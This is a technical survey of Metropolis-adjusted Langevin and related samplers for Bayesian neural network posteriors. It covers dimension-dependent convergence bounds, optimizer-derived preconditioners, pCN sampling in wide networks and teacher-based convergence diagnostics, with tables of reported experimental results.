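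$$\frac{\beta^{4/3}}{\alpha^{3/2}}\,\sqrt d\;\log\frac{M_0}{\varepsilon}\;\log\Big(d\kappa+\frac{M_0}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

They also construct targets in this class on which MALA needs at least order $\sqrt d$ steps, so nobody can improve the exponent for the class as a whole. For a standard Gaussian the order is $d^{1/3}$, which matches the scaling limit. According to *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), Wu, Schmidler and Chen proved a bound of order $\kappa\sqrt d$ from a warm start, which makes the dependence on uneven widths explicit.

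Zhang and colleagues give a rate of order $d$ for the same class without a warm start. The next table lists the dimension factors for 11 million weights. It omits constants, logarithms and the condition number, so the entries are useful for comparison but are not step counts.

| | Standard Gaussian | Whole smooth, strongly log-concave class |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | $d^{1/3}\approx222$ | $d^{1/2}\approx3{,}317$ |
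| Start at or near the peak | $d^{1/2}\approx3{,}317$ | $d=11{,}000{,}000$ |

Warmth is a severe requirement. A chain started exactly at the trained weights has no finite $M_0$, and adding noise to those weights makes $M_0$ finite but can leave it enormous. Suppose the target is a standard Gaussian and the chain starts from a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation in every direction. The starting density at the centre is $2^d$ times too high, so $M_0=2^d$. For 11 million weights, $\log M_0$ is about 7.6 million. It enters the bound of Chewi and colleagues twice, so the $\sqrt d$ alone is no longer a useful guide to the bound's size. Halving the standard deviation would be a small error in a spread estimate for one input, but $M_0$ multiplies that error across all $d$ directions.

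*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* describes a result by Altschuler and Chewi, who showed that an unadjusted Langevin method with momentum reaches a warm start in order $\sqrt d$ steps. MALA can then start from there, and the total stays at order $\sqrt d$. But the proof also assumes a well-behaved target.

Neural networks break most of these assumptions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. If the prior treats the units alike, the posterior therefore has many identical peaks, whereas a strongly log-concave distribution has only one. ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, also create kinks where the gradient jumps, so the curvature has no upper bound.

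Tang and Yang (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithms for Bayesian Posterior Sampling*, assume neither smoothness nor a log-concave target. They use the fact that a posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate. For posteriors close enough to Gaussian, they prove a bound with factors of $d^{1/3}$ and $\kappa$ after burn-in, and they show that MALA cannot do better on Gaussian targets. Their result requires the number of parameters to stay below a certain power of the number of training examples, divided by a logarithm. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and many directions in weight space then keep their prior width, as in the regression example.

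None of these theorems gives a step count for a real network, and failing to meet their conditions doesn't prove that a network's predictions are wrong. The theorems concern how closely the chain matches the posterior over all the weights. A chain that visits only one of the identical peaks is far from matching that posterior, but its predictions are unaffected because the other peaks contain the same functions. The shortfall in the regression example is more serious because it occurs in a direction that changes the prediction.

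## Preconditioners taken from the training optimizer

In the two-feature example, one direction was 100 times as wide as the other, and a step short enough for the narrow direction hardly moved the chain along the wide one. A preconditioner equal to the posterior covariance would have removed the difference, but that matrix is not available for a large network. A possible substitute is the running record that Adam and related optimizers keep, during training, of the size of each weight's gradient, which roughly measures how steep the loss is along that weight.

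### What the matrix should be

Hird and Livingstone treat preconditioning as a change of variables. MALA with preconditioner $M$ is equivalent to running plain MALA on the rescaled weights $M^{-1/2}\theta$ and converting the results back. If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and $M=\Sigma$, the rescaled posterior has variance 1 in every direction. For 11 million weights, however, $\Sigma$ has about $1.2\times10^{14}$ entries and would take about 480 terabytes to store in single precision.

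For a posterior that isn't Gaussian, the covariance may not even be the right target. Titsias (2023), in *Optimal Preconditioning and Fisher Adaptive Langevin Sampling*, derives a different matrix by asking which $M$ allows the largest step. For a chain already at equilibrium, one step without the acceptance test covers an average squared distance of

$$J=h\,\mathrm{tr}(M)+\tfrac{h^2}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}(M\mathcal I M),\qquad \mathcal I=\mathbb E_\pi\big[g(\theta)g(\theta)^\top\big].$$

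Titsias caps $J$ to limit the discretization error and fixes the trace of $M$. The first term then depends only on $h$, so the best $M$ minimizes $\mathrm{tr}(M\mathcal I M)$. Setting its derivative with respect to $M$ equal to a multiple of the identity gives $M\propto\mathcal I^{-1}$. The matrix $\mathcal I$, which Titsias calls the Fisher matrix, is also the average curvature of the negative log posterior.

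For a Gaussian posterior, the inverse Fisher matrix $\mathcal I^{-1}$ equals the covariance $\Sigma$, but the two differ sharply when the posterior has separate peaks. If the posterior of one weight has two equal peaks at $-5$ and $5$, each with standard deviation 1, its variance is 26 because it includes the distance between the peaks, while $\mathcal I^{-1}$ is about 1, the variance of a single peak. A short chain in a neural network stays near one peak, so $\mathcal I^{-1}$ is better than $\Sigma$ for setting its step size.

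### Learning the matrix during burn-in

Titsias's Fisher adaptive MALA estimates $\mathcal I^{-1}$ while the chain runs. After 500 steps of plain MALA, it starts a running sum of outer products of gradient vectors, plus a damping constant times the identity, and uses the inverse of this sum as $M$. It updates the inverse directly with a matrix identity, so each update takes on the order of $d^2$ operations instead of $d^3$.

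Raw gradients would bias the estimate early on, because their average isn't zero while the chain is still approaching the bulk of the posterior. The algorithm therefore uses the difference between the gradients at the proposed and current weights, multiplied by the square root of the acceptance probability. It also tunes the step size towards an acceptance rate of 0.574. The acceptance test doesn't need $M^{-1}$, because the proposal ratio simplifies to

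$$\log\frac{q(\theta\mid\theta')}{q(\theta'\mid\theta)}=\tfrac12\Big(\theta-\theta'-\tfrac h4Mg(\theta')\Big)^{\!\top}g(\theta')-\tfrac12\Big(\theta'-\theta-\tfrac h4Mg(\theta)\Big)^{\!\top}g(\theta).$$

In the experiments, Titsias adapted the sampler for 20,000 burn-in steps, froze it, and collected 20,000 more. The largest problem was a logistic regression that tells handwritten fives from sixes, with 785 weights and 11,339 training images. For the weight with the lowest ESS, the results were:

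| Sampler | Lowest ESS from 20,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Plain MALA | 2.9 |
| MALA with a covariance learned from the chain's positions | 3.0 |
| HMC, ten leapfrog steps per proposal | 114 |
| Fisher adaptive MALA | 440 |

The covariance method does poorly because a chain that has barely moved along a wide direction has a small sample variance there. In the two-feature example, a matrix estimated from 1,000 steps of one chain would give a variance of about 0.016 where the true value is 1. Hird and Livingstone saw a similar effect in regression models with up to 20 unknowns. A covariance estimated from 10,000 poorly mixing draws performed much worse than one from a better run of 100,000, while the Fisher matrix performed only slightly worse with the poorer draws.

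Fisher adaptive MALA still needs a $d\times d$ matrix and tens of thousands of passes over the data. For networks with millions of weights, the usual fallback is a diagonal matrix, which stores one number per weight.

### When a fixed or diagonal matrix fails

Hird and Livingstone show that a fixed preconditioning matrix $M$ works well when the curvature of the negative log posterior is nearly the same everywhere. If the curvature is $A+B(\theta)$ with $B$ small, choosing $M=A^{-1}$ brings the condition number close to 1. They also give an example of a target that no fixed matrix improves. Its curvature along each axis varies over the full allowed range as the chain moves, so a rescaling that suits one region is wrong in another.

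Their example of a harmful diagonal preconditioner uses the exact variances of a strongly correlated five-dimensional Gaussian. Preconditioning raised the condition number from about 4,400 to 8,100 and clearly lowered the effective sample size of random walk Metropolis in three of the five dimensions.

The ReLU architecture creates correlations of this kind. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so the likelihood is constant along a curve that isn't aligned with any single weight's axis.

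### Why the matrix has to stop changing

If $M$ depends on the current weights, the acceptance formula needs a correction. The forward proposal has covariance $hM(\theta)$ and the reverse proposal has covariance $hM(\theta')$. Each density must use its own matrix, and their normalizing constants no longer cancel. The log acceptance ratio gains the term

$$\tfrac12\log\det M(\theta)-\tfrac12\log\det M(\theta').$$

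With this correction, MALA still leaves the posterior unchanged. The correction is not enough if $M$ depends on the chain's past, as it does when $M$ is built from running averages of gradients like Adam's, because the next state then no longer depends on the current weights alone.

Unadjusted samplers have no acceptance ratio to correct, so they need an extra drift term made of derivatives of $M$ with respect to the weights. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) states that this term vanishes when $M$ is constant. The paper also contrasts sampling with optimization, where the matrix rescales only the gradient. An optimizer can therefore change its matrix at every step without the correction, but a sampler that uses the same rule needs it.

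Several samplers still copy the optimizer's preconditioner. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that pSGLD, a widely cited preconditioned form of SGLD, omits the correction term for how the preconditioner changes with the weights, because the term takes a lot of computation. The samples are then biased unless the preconditioner is nearly constant where the posterior has most of its probability. With a single weight and very small steps, the long-run density becomes proportional to $\pi(\theta)/M(\theta)$, because the chain spends more time where it moves slowly. Optimizer-style rules make $M$ large where gradients are small, so this bias takes probability away from flat regions.

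Rajpal and colleagues avoid the term by adapting one step size shared by all weights and weighting each sample by the length of its step. On MNIST, their method made no difference with a Gaussian prior. With a horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights strongly towards zero, the average negative log probability of the correct labels fell from 0.086 to 0.080. But a single step size can't lengthen steps in wide directions relative to narrow ones, so it doesn't address the shortfall in the two-feature example.

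### AdamW's statistics as a mass matrix

If the matrix is complete before sampling starts, no correction is necessary. Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, take it from AdamW, a common variant of Adam. At each training step, AdamW computes the gradient $u_t$ of the loss on a minibatch and updates two running averages for every weight:

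$$\mu_t=\beta_1\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)u_t,\qquad \nu_t=\beta_2\nu_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)u_t^2 .$$

It then moves each weight by an amount proportional to $\mu_t/\sqrt{\nu_t}$, after small corrections. These averages are normally of no further use once training ends. Schlager and colleagues turn their final values, at step $T$, into a diagonal mass matrix, which is the inverse of a preconditioner: a weight with a large mass takes short steps. They test three versions, each with a small constant $\epsilon$ that keeps the mass above zero:

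| Version | Mass of each weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $u_T^2+\epsilon$ |
| First moment | $\mu_T^2+\epsilon$ |
| Second moment | $\sqrt{\nu_T}+\epsilon$ |

The sampler is stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), not MALA. It uses minibatch gradients, momentum and friction, and has no acceptance test. Its samples therefore contain errors from the step size and the minibatches, and a better mass matrix won't necessarily remove either.

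Giving each weight its own mass proved unstable. On three of the five datasets, only one of the three versions produced a result. On the bike-rental data, that version had an LPPD of 0.565, worse than the 0.583 of a deep ensemble without sampling. The main experiments therefore use one mass per layer. Schlager and colleagues average the masses within each layer and divide by the smallest layer average, so no weight takes a longer step than the global step size allows.

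Each task used 4 to 10 chains, each from a separately trained network. The SGHMC chains with a fixed mass matrix had no warm-up. AdaSGHMC, also included in the comparison, learns its mass matrix during a warm-up of 5,000 steps, or 500 for the language model. The table gives LPPD (higher is better) for every task except the language model, for which it gives perplexity (lower is better).

| Task (number of weights) | Deep ensemble | SGHMC, no preconditioner | Gradient | First moment | Second moment | AdaSGHMC |
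|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (10,000) | 0.583 | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.640 | 0.618 |
| Protein structure (10,000) | −0.717 | −0.643 | −0.617 | −0.627 | −0.600 | −0.691 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images (60,000) | −0.232 | −0.222 | −0.210 | −0.212 | −0.221 | −0.220 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (428,000) | −0.305 | −0.264 | −0.258 | −0.264 | −0.262 | −0.294 |
| Shakespeare text, perplexity (10.8 million) | 4.369 | 4.265 | 4.285 | 4.280 | 4.289 | 4.338 |
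| Average gain over deep ensemble | | 7.3% | 10.1% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 3.8% |

Most of the gain comes from sampling itself. Preconditioning adds two or three percentage points to the average, but these are hard to interpret because changing the target's units in a regression task shifts every LPPD by a constant and so changes the percentages.

On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient version's advantage over no preconditioner is 0.011, more than ten times the standard error over three runs. On the bike data, the advantage is only slightly larger than one standard error. The language model, the largest network by a factor of 25, gains nothing from preconditioning.

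The method does have practical advantages. On CIFAR-10, preconditioned chains performed well over a wider range of step sizes. The gradient and first-moment versions also worked best without a warm-up, and skipping a 5,000-step warm-up before 10,000 sampling steps saves a third of the sampling computation. The second-moment version improved with a longer warm-up.

AdaSGHMC did worse on average than the fixed matrices. Its warm-up overwrote its initial mass matrix, and all its chains ended with nearly the same one, while the fixed matrices differed more from chain to chain. Schlager and colleagues suspect that this loss of diversity hurt the predictions. Their explanation is plausible but indirect, because chains with identical mass matrices can still sample very different networks, and they don't report how much the sampled networks disagreed.

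All the test data came from the same datasets as the training data, so the study doesn't show whether the spread grows on unfamiliar inputs. It also has no reference posterior for checking the spread on familiar ones.

### Where the training gradient vanishes

The case for reusing AdamW's statistics relies on the log posterior being roughly quadratic near a peak. A mass matrix equal to the curvature there would give a condition number of 1. AdamW's average squared gradient $\nu$ roughly estimates the part of that curvature that comes from the data, up to a constant factor.

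The second-moment version takes the square root of this estimate. A weight with curvature $c$ then gets a mass proportional to $\sqrt c$, and its curvature after rescaling is $c/\sqrt c=\sqrt c$. Even if $\nu$ were a perfect estimate, a condition number of 10,000 would fall only to 100.

The gradient version has no square root, but it depends on a single minibatch. Near a peak, the average gradient is close to zero and $u_T$ is mostly noise. If the noise is Gaussian, among weights with the same curvature, the mass at the 90th percentile is about 170 times the mass at the 10th. The first-moment version has the same problem, because $\mu_T$ is also a single noisy number that gets squared. Averaging over a layer removes most of this noise, which is probably part of why the layer-wise method is more stable.

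A more serious problem arises in directions that the training data don't constrain. There $u_t$ is zero at every step, so all three versions give the weight a mass of exactly $\epsilon$. This constant, which is meant to prevent division by zero, then sets the step size. The correct mass would depend on the prior, but $\mu$ and $\nu$ contain no direct information about the prior's width, because AdamW applies weight decay, which plays the role of a Gaussian prior, separately from the gradient.

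The two-feature example shows how much this matters. With minibatches of 128 examples, $\sqrt\nu$ is about 0.088 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The ideal preconditioner would make the second weight's entry 10,000 times the first's. The second-moment version gives:

| $\epsilon$ | Ratio of the two preconditioner entries | Condition number afterwards | Slower direction |
|---|---|---|---|
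| $10^{-8}$ | 8,800,000 | 880 | familiar |
| $10^{-6}$ | 88,000 | 8.8 | familiar |
| $8.8\times10^{-6}$ | 10,000 | 1 | neither |
| $10^{-4}$ | 880 | 11 | unfamiliar |
| $10^{-2}$ | 9.8 | 1,000 | unfamiliar |

If $\epsilon$ is too small, steps along the second weight are far too long, and the user has to reduce the global step size until the chain hardly moves along the first. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the unfamiliar spread is again too small. The right value also depends on the prior. With a prior variance of 100 instead of 1, $\epsilon$ should be 100 times smaller, although the training gradients near the fitted weights would be almost the same.

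Using one mass per layer prevents the extremely long steps but removes most of the benefit. In a fully connected network, a weight attached to an always-black pixel gets the same mass as a weight attached to an informative pixel in the same layer, so the preconditioner doesn't even out their widths. It may also slow movement along the wide directions. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the first and last layers had the largest masses and therefore the shortest steps. If a fully connected network followed the same pattern, the weights on black pixels would move more slowly than with no preconditioner at the same global step size. Izmailov and colleagues proved that these weights can keep their full prior width. LPPD on familiar images would not reveal the problem.

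Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty with a different method in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure starts from a trained network and repeatedly picks a random training input, draws a label from the network's own predicted probabilities, and takes a gradient step towards that label. The steps shrink over time, and the final weights count as one sample. A martingale posterior has no explicit prior and no acceptance test.

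The experiment used an MNIST classifier with 47,154 weights and ran a million steps for each of 100 samples. The preconditioner was the inverse of a diagonal Fisher estimate, with 0.0001 added to every entry. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Preconditioner | Mutual information | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 98.8% |
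| Diagonal, recomputed every 500 steps | 0.17 | 0.06 | 98.6% |
| Diagonal, running average | 0.91 | 0.33 | 98.0% |
| Diagonal, fixed | 1.88 | 0.61 | 98.4% |

Without a preconditioner, the 100 networks were practically copies of the trained one and expressed almost no uncertainty from limited data. With the fixed diagonal preconditioner, they disagreed almost as much as ten classes allow (the maximum is 2.30 nats), although their averaged prediction was still usually right. The correct amount of disagreement is unknown because no exact posterior is available for this network, but the calibration error with the fixed diagonal shows that the networks disagreed far too much on these familiar images.

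More than half of the diagonal Fisher entries were exactly zero. For those weights, the preconditioner depended only on the added constant and multiplied any gradient by 10,000 before the global scaling. The zeros in the fixed diagonal came from 6,000 held-out images, so a training image that did produce a gradient for such a weight could change that weight by a large amount. Zhumekenov and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the correlations that a diagonal matrix ignores and suggest that ReLU activations made it worse, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

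They also tested a network with 20 weights, where a self-tuning form of HMC gave a reference mutual information of 0.0115 within one peak. The fixed diagonal came close, at 0.0131, but the version without a preconditioner gave 0.171, about 15 times too high. Omitting the preconditioner therefore produced far too much disagreement in the small network and almost none in the larger one.

The preconditioner helps determine the final distribution in a martingale posterior, whereas a fixed preconditioner in MALA affects only the chain's speed. A bad $\epsilon$ in MALA therefore leads to rejected proposals or slow movement, but not to a wrong long-run distribution.

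### Taking the step size from the prior

Another family of samplers avoids the $\epsilon$ problem by building the prior into the proposal. Suppose the prior gives every weight an independent standard Gaussian distribution. The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson (pCN) sampler proposes

$$\theta'=\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,\theta+\beta\,\xi,$$

where $\beta$ is a step size between 0 and 1 and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. If $\theta$ has variance 1, so does $\theta'$, because $(1-\beta^2)+\beta^2=1$. A MALA proposal for the same Gaussian has variance $(1-h/2)^2+h=1+h^2/4$. For this target, the excess is what forces MALA to shorten its steps as the number of weights grows. pCN needs no such reduction here and never rejects a proposal.

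A real posterior isn't a standard Gaussian, but a very wide network's posterior can be close to one after a change of variables. *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti, 2025) uses a change of variables that Hron and colleagues introduced for the last layer. Given the earlier layers, the last layer is a Bayesian linear regression on the hidden units' outputs. Its posterior covariance has the same formula as $\Sigma$ in the regression example, with a prior variance of 1. The method subtracts the regression's posterior mean from the last-layer weights and uses this covariance to rescale them, which amounts to an ideal preconditioner for that layer. The covariance changes with the earlier weights, but the transformed density accounts for this exactly.

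Hron and colleagues proved that the transformed posterior approaches a standard Gaussian as the layers get wider. Building on this result, Pezzetti and colleagues proved that the acceptance probability of pCN tends to 1 in the same limit for any fixed $\beta$. They proved the same for pCNL, a Langevin version of pCN that adds the gradient of the log-likelihood to the proposal.

In a direction that the data don't inform, the prior determines how fast the chain spreads. If the sampler accepts every proposal, a chain that starts at zero has variance $1-(1-\beta^2)^k$ after $k$ steps. It reaches 95% of the prior variance in 74 steps with $\beta=0.2$, but needs about 30,000 with $\beta=0.01$. The theorem is therefore valuable because it allows large steps.

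Pezzetti and colleagues tested the samplers on networks with one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units, using 256 CIFAR-10 images and a million steps per chain. As width increased, the acceptance rates of pCN and pCNL rose, while MALA's generally fell. At the two larger step sizes, 0.1 and 0.2, pCN and pCNL had a higher ESS in wider networks. In the widest networks, pCN did about as well as pCNL without needing gradients, but in narrower ones it did much worse. All the samplers used the same step size, which puts MALA at a disadvantage because a user would normally reduce its step size as the network grows. Doing so would restore the acceptance rate but also slow the chain.

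The theorem assumes Gaussian noise on the labels and doesn't cover the softmax outputs of an ordinary classifier, so the experiments treated class labels as numbers to be predicted by regression. The transformed density also requires the determinant of a matrix with as many rows as there are training examples or last-layer inputs, whichever is fewer. This is easy to compute with 256 images but takes much more computation when both numbers are large. The result also describes a limit in which the network's hidden features stop adapting to the data, and D'Angelo and Henning found that even exact posteriors are a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs in this limit.

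## Small networks where the right answer is known

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network like the MNIST classifier of Zhumekenov and colleagues, but with synthetic labels, one exact draw from the posterior is available before sampling starts. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023) used this fact to build a convergence test in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*.

### A free draw from the posterior

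The test first draws the weights $\theta_*$ of a "teacher" network from the prior. The teacher labels a set of training inputs, with noise added according to the likelihood. A "student" network with the same architecture is then given the inputs and labels but not $\theta_*$, and the sampler explores the student's posterior.

The teacher's weights are themselves a draw from that posterior. This recipe produces the pair $(\theta_*,\mathcal D)$ with probability density

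$$p(\theta_*)\,p(\mathcal D\mid\theta_*)=p(\mathcal D)\,p(\theta_*\mid\mathcal D).$$

The right-hand side describes a different procedure, which draws the dataset first and then draws weights from its posterior. Both procedures give pairs of weights and datasets with the same distribution, so for a fixed dataset, the teacher has the same distribution as any other posterior draw.

A chain started at the teacher therefore has no initialization error, and comparing another chain with it can reveal initialization error in the other. Piccioli and colleagues run the two side by side and track the test error, the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs on new inputs. The test error of the teacher-started chain begins at zero, rises to its equilibrium level and fluctuates there. A chain started elsewhere has not reached the posterior until its test error falls to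 the same level. Even then it may differ from the posterior in other ways, so the time at which the two curves merge is only a lower bound on the time needed to reach the posterior.

The same reasoning gives a check on the spread. If $\theta$ is a posterior draw independent of the teacher, then $f(x;\theta_*)$ and $f(x;\theta)$, the two networks' outputs at an input $x$, are independent draws from one distribution. Averaged over many teachers and datasets,

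$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x;\theta_*)-f(x;\theta))^2\big]=2\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x;\theta)\mid\mathcal D)\big].$$

Sampled networks should therefore differ from the teacher as much as they differ from one another. If they differ from the teacher by much more, the samples' spread is too small. The identity holds at any input, even one unlike the training data, but Piccioli and colleagues drew their test inputs from the same Gaussian distribution as their training inputs.

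The basic idea appeared earlier in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015), which used simulated data to obtain an exact posterior sample. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) used such samples to bound how far a sampler's output is from the true posterior.

### Three diagnostics on one chain

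Piccioli and colleagues compared their test with standard diagnostics on a network with 50 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU units and one output. The network had 521 weights and biases, and the training set had 2,084 examples, four times as many.

This comparison used a Gibbs sampler rather than MALA. A Gibbs sampler redraws one group of variables at a time from its exact distribution given all the others. To make those distributions tractable, Piccioli and colleagues changed the model by adding a little Gaussian noise before and after each hidden unit's activation. The sampler has no step size and never rejects a move, so its step counts don't carry over to MALA.

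For a chain started with every variable at zero, the diagnostics gave very different answers:

| Diagnostic | Sign of convergence | Steps until it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Score test | The gradient of the log posterior fluctuates around zero | 20 |
| R-hat | The network's outputs vary no more across two chains than within each | about 60,000 |
| Teacher test | The test error merges with that of the teacher-started chain | about 100,000 |

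The score test relies on the gradient of the log posterior averaging zero under the posterior. But the gradient also averages roughly zero while a chain moves around inside one small region, so passing the test is weak evidence that the region is the right one.

R-hat did fairly well here, partly because one of its two chains started from the teacher, which is not available with real data.

Piccioli and colleagues computed R-hat on the outputs, not the weights. Because hidden units are interchangeable, R-hat on the weights can be far above 1 even after convergence. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) likewise concludes that classical diagnostics are not useful for the weights of Bayesian neural networks, because of such symmetries and because within-chain variance differs greatly between layers.

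### Two stuck chains that agree

Piccioli and colleagues also started two Gibbs chains at independent random draws from the prior. Both got stuck on the same plateau, at a test error of about 0.001, above the level of the teacher-started chain. Once they were there, R-hat dropped close to 1 and stayed there. The test error was also flat, so a user who looked for a stable curve would also have concluded that the chains had converged.

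In the two-feature regression example, R-hat was high because the chains had drifted apart. Here the chains started apart but ended up with similar, incorrect outputs, so R-hat didn't reveal the problem. Pooling the two chains would hardly have widened the spread either.

The plateau is also a good fit by ordinary standards. A squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an error of about 0.03, while a typical output under this prior has a size of about 0.8. This is consistent with *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, in which Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) found that unconverged chains could still give highly accurate predictions on classification tasks.

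R-hat might have detected the stuck pair of chains if a strict cutoff, such as the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, had been applied to each test input with more chains. The reported value is an average over test inputs, from two chains, in blocks of 50 recorded outputs. Piccioli and colleagues also plotted the percentiles across inputs, and these were farther from 1 for the stuck pair than for the pair that converged. Even so, they think a user could read the sudden drop and the flat curve after it as convergence.

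### How long MALA took

The MALA results come from a separate experiment with the same architecture but without the extra noise inside the network. Piccioli and colleagues generated 72 datasets, each with its own teacher, and gave every run 5.5 hours on one processor core. They started MALA and HMC from tiny random weights and varied the label noise that the sampler assumed. The labels contained no noise, so the teacher was only approximately a draw from the posterior, but Piccioli and colleagues saw no effect of this on the test.

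The share of runs that reached equilibrium in time fell for every sampler as the assumed noise shrank. Less noise makes the posterior narrower in the directions the data constrain, so the step size has to shrink too. The table shows the best MALA step sizes from a coarse search, in the paper's units, where the step size is $h/2$.

| Assumed noise variance | Step size, started at the teacher | Step size, started near zero | Steps per run, started near zero |
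|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 11 million |
| 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 11 million |
| 0.0001 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 11 million |
| 0.00001 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-11}$ | 11 million |

At a noise variance of 0.001, the chain that started near zero needed steps 100 times smaller than the chain that started at the teacher. The theory of Christensen and colleagues also predicts that a chain needs smaller steps when it is away from equilibrium, although the theory covers much simpler targets.

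In the last row, after 11 million such steps, $kh$ is only about 0.0002, while the prior variance of a first-layer weight is 0.02. By the formula for a Gaussian posterior, a direction that the data do not constrain would have gained only about 1% of its variance.

Piccioli and colleagues report average times to equilibrium at one noise setting, chosen so that the samplers reached similar test errors:

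| Sampler | Average time among runs that arrived |
|---|---|
| HMC | 130 seconds |
| MALA | 2,700 seconds |
| Gibbs, with noise inside the network | 3,200 seconds |
| HMC, with noise inside the network | 12,500 seconds |

MALA takes at least 1.5 million steps in 2,700 seconds, since 11 million fitted into the time limit. The averages exclude runs that failed to arrive, so they overstate the samplers' speed. HMC was the fastest sampler when it arrived, but it arrived about 20% less often than the Gibbs sampler.

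The same study includes two networks trained on MNIST. On one with 12 hidden units, the test error took about 500 seconds to level off with the Gibbs sampler, HMC and MALA. On a small convolutional network, it took about 100 seconds with HMC and MALA and 800 with the Gibbs sampler. The MNIST labels have no known teacher, so Piccioli and colleagues had to rely on the test error levelling off, which had been misleading on the plateau.

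These times are for MALA without a preconditioner or a trained start. A good preconditioner would probably shorten them. A trained start would skip the initial descent, but it could place the chain on a plateau. The evidence is also limited to a network of 521 parameters with synthetic labels from a teacher, and a sampler that works on those labels may do worse on real ones.

### Plateaus in larger networks

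Larger networks also have plateaus. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from physics to calculate the lowest test error any student can achieve, in the limit where the numbers of inputs and hidden units grow together. The paper checks the result on networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, about 11,000 weights. HMC chains started close to the teacher reached the predicted error.

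Without that start, the outcome depends on the teacher. For some teachers, particularly those whose output weights take only a few discrete values, all the training algorithms that Barbier and colleagues tried got trapped, including two Bayesian samplers. The trapped student had learned the best quadratic approximation of the teacher, but its hidden units did not match the teacher's. They argue that for many teachers the time needed to find the match grows exponentially with the number of inputs. However, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports that HMC can find the matching solution in a feasible time for teachers with Gaussian weights.

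Because of the possible exponential delay, *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) starts HMC with some of the student's weights already at their true values. Such a run can confirm what equilibrium looks like, but it doesn't show how long an ordinary chain would take to reach it.

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate formula for the mean and variance of a deep network's predictions and compares it with long sampling runs. One task was to tell cars from planes in 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, using ReLU networks with 200 units per layer. The formula agreed well with the sampling runs for networks with up to five hidden layers.

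With six or more, the chains went through what Baglioni and colleagues call a transient phase. The training and test errors levelled off and fluctuated as if at equilibrium, then both dropped to a new level. The false equilibrium lasted up to millions of updates, depending on the sampler. Baglioni and colleagues saw chains leave it but never return. MALA, unadjusted Langevin, pCN and a self-tuning HMC all reached the same final level, so the drop was not specific to one algorithm.

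The approximate formula matched the errors in the transient phase but not in the final one, so a user who stopped the chain when its errors were flat and agreed with the theory would have stopped too early. The later drop in error occurred in deep networks with many training examples per hidden unit and low assumed noise, and it may not occur in every network. But it shows that errors can level off before the chain reaches its final phase, on real images as well as on synthetic labels.

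### Local geometry in deep linear networks

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which a different kind of right answer is known. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, with no activation function between them. The output is a linear function of the input, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the loss has large flat regions, as it does in ordinary networks.

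They test whether a sampler recovers the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes how the volume of good weights near an optimum shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss $\epsilon$ shrinks. Up to a logarithmic factor,

$$\text{volume}\ \propto\ \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

With two weights and a loss of $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a disc with area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $\theta_1^2$ alone, the region is a strip with width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\frac12$. Flat directions therefore lower $\lambda$. Mathematicians have recently derived the exact value of $\lambda$ for deep linear networks.

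Hitchcock and Hoogland start a chain at a known optimum $\theta_0$ and estimate

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss along the chain}-\text{loss at }\theta_0\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, one million, and $\beta=1/\log n$ weakens the influence of the data. A Gaussian prior centred on $\theta_0$ keeps the chain close to that point. Each estimate uses one chain of 50,000 minibatch steps and discards the first 90%.

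The study compared five samplers, none of which has an acceptance test. Two were versions of SGLD with preconditioners taken from the optimizers Adam and RMSProp. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but these two were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. They were still the best at 100 million weights, though by a smaller margin than at 10 million. With plain SGLD, many runs diverged at the same step sizes that gave the right average. An acceptance test would reject such diverging steps, but the chain might then hardly move.

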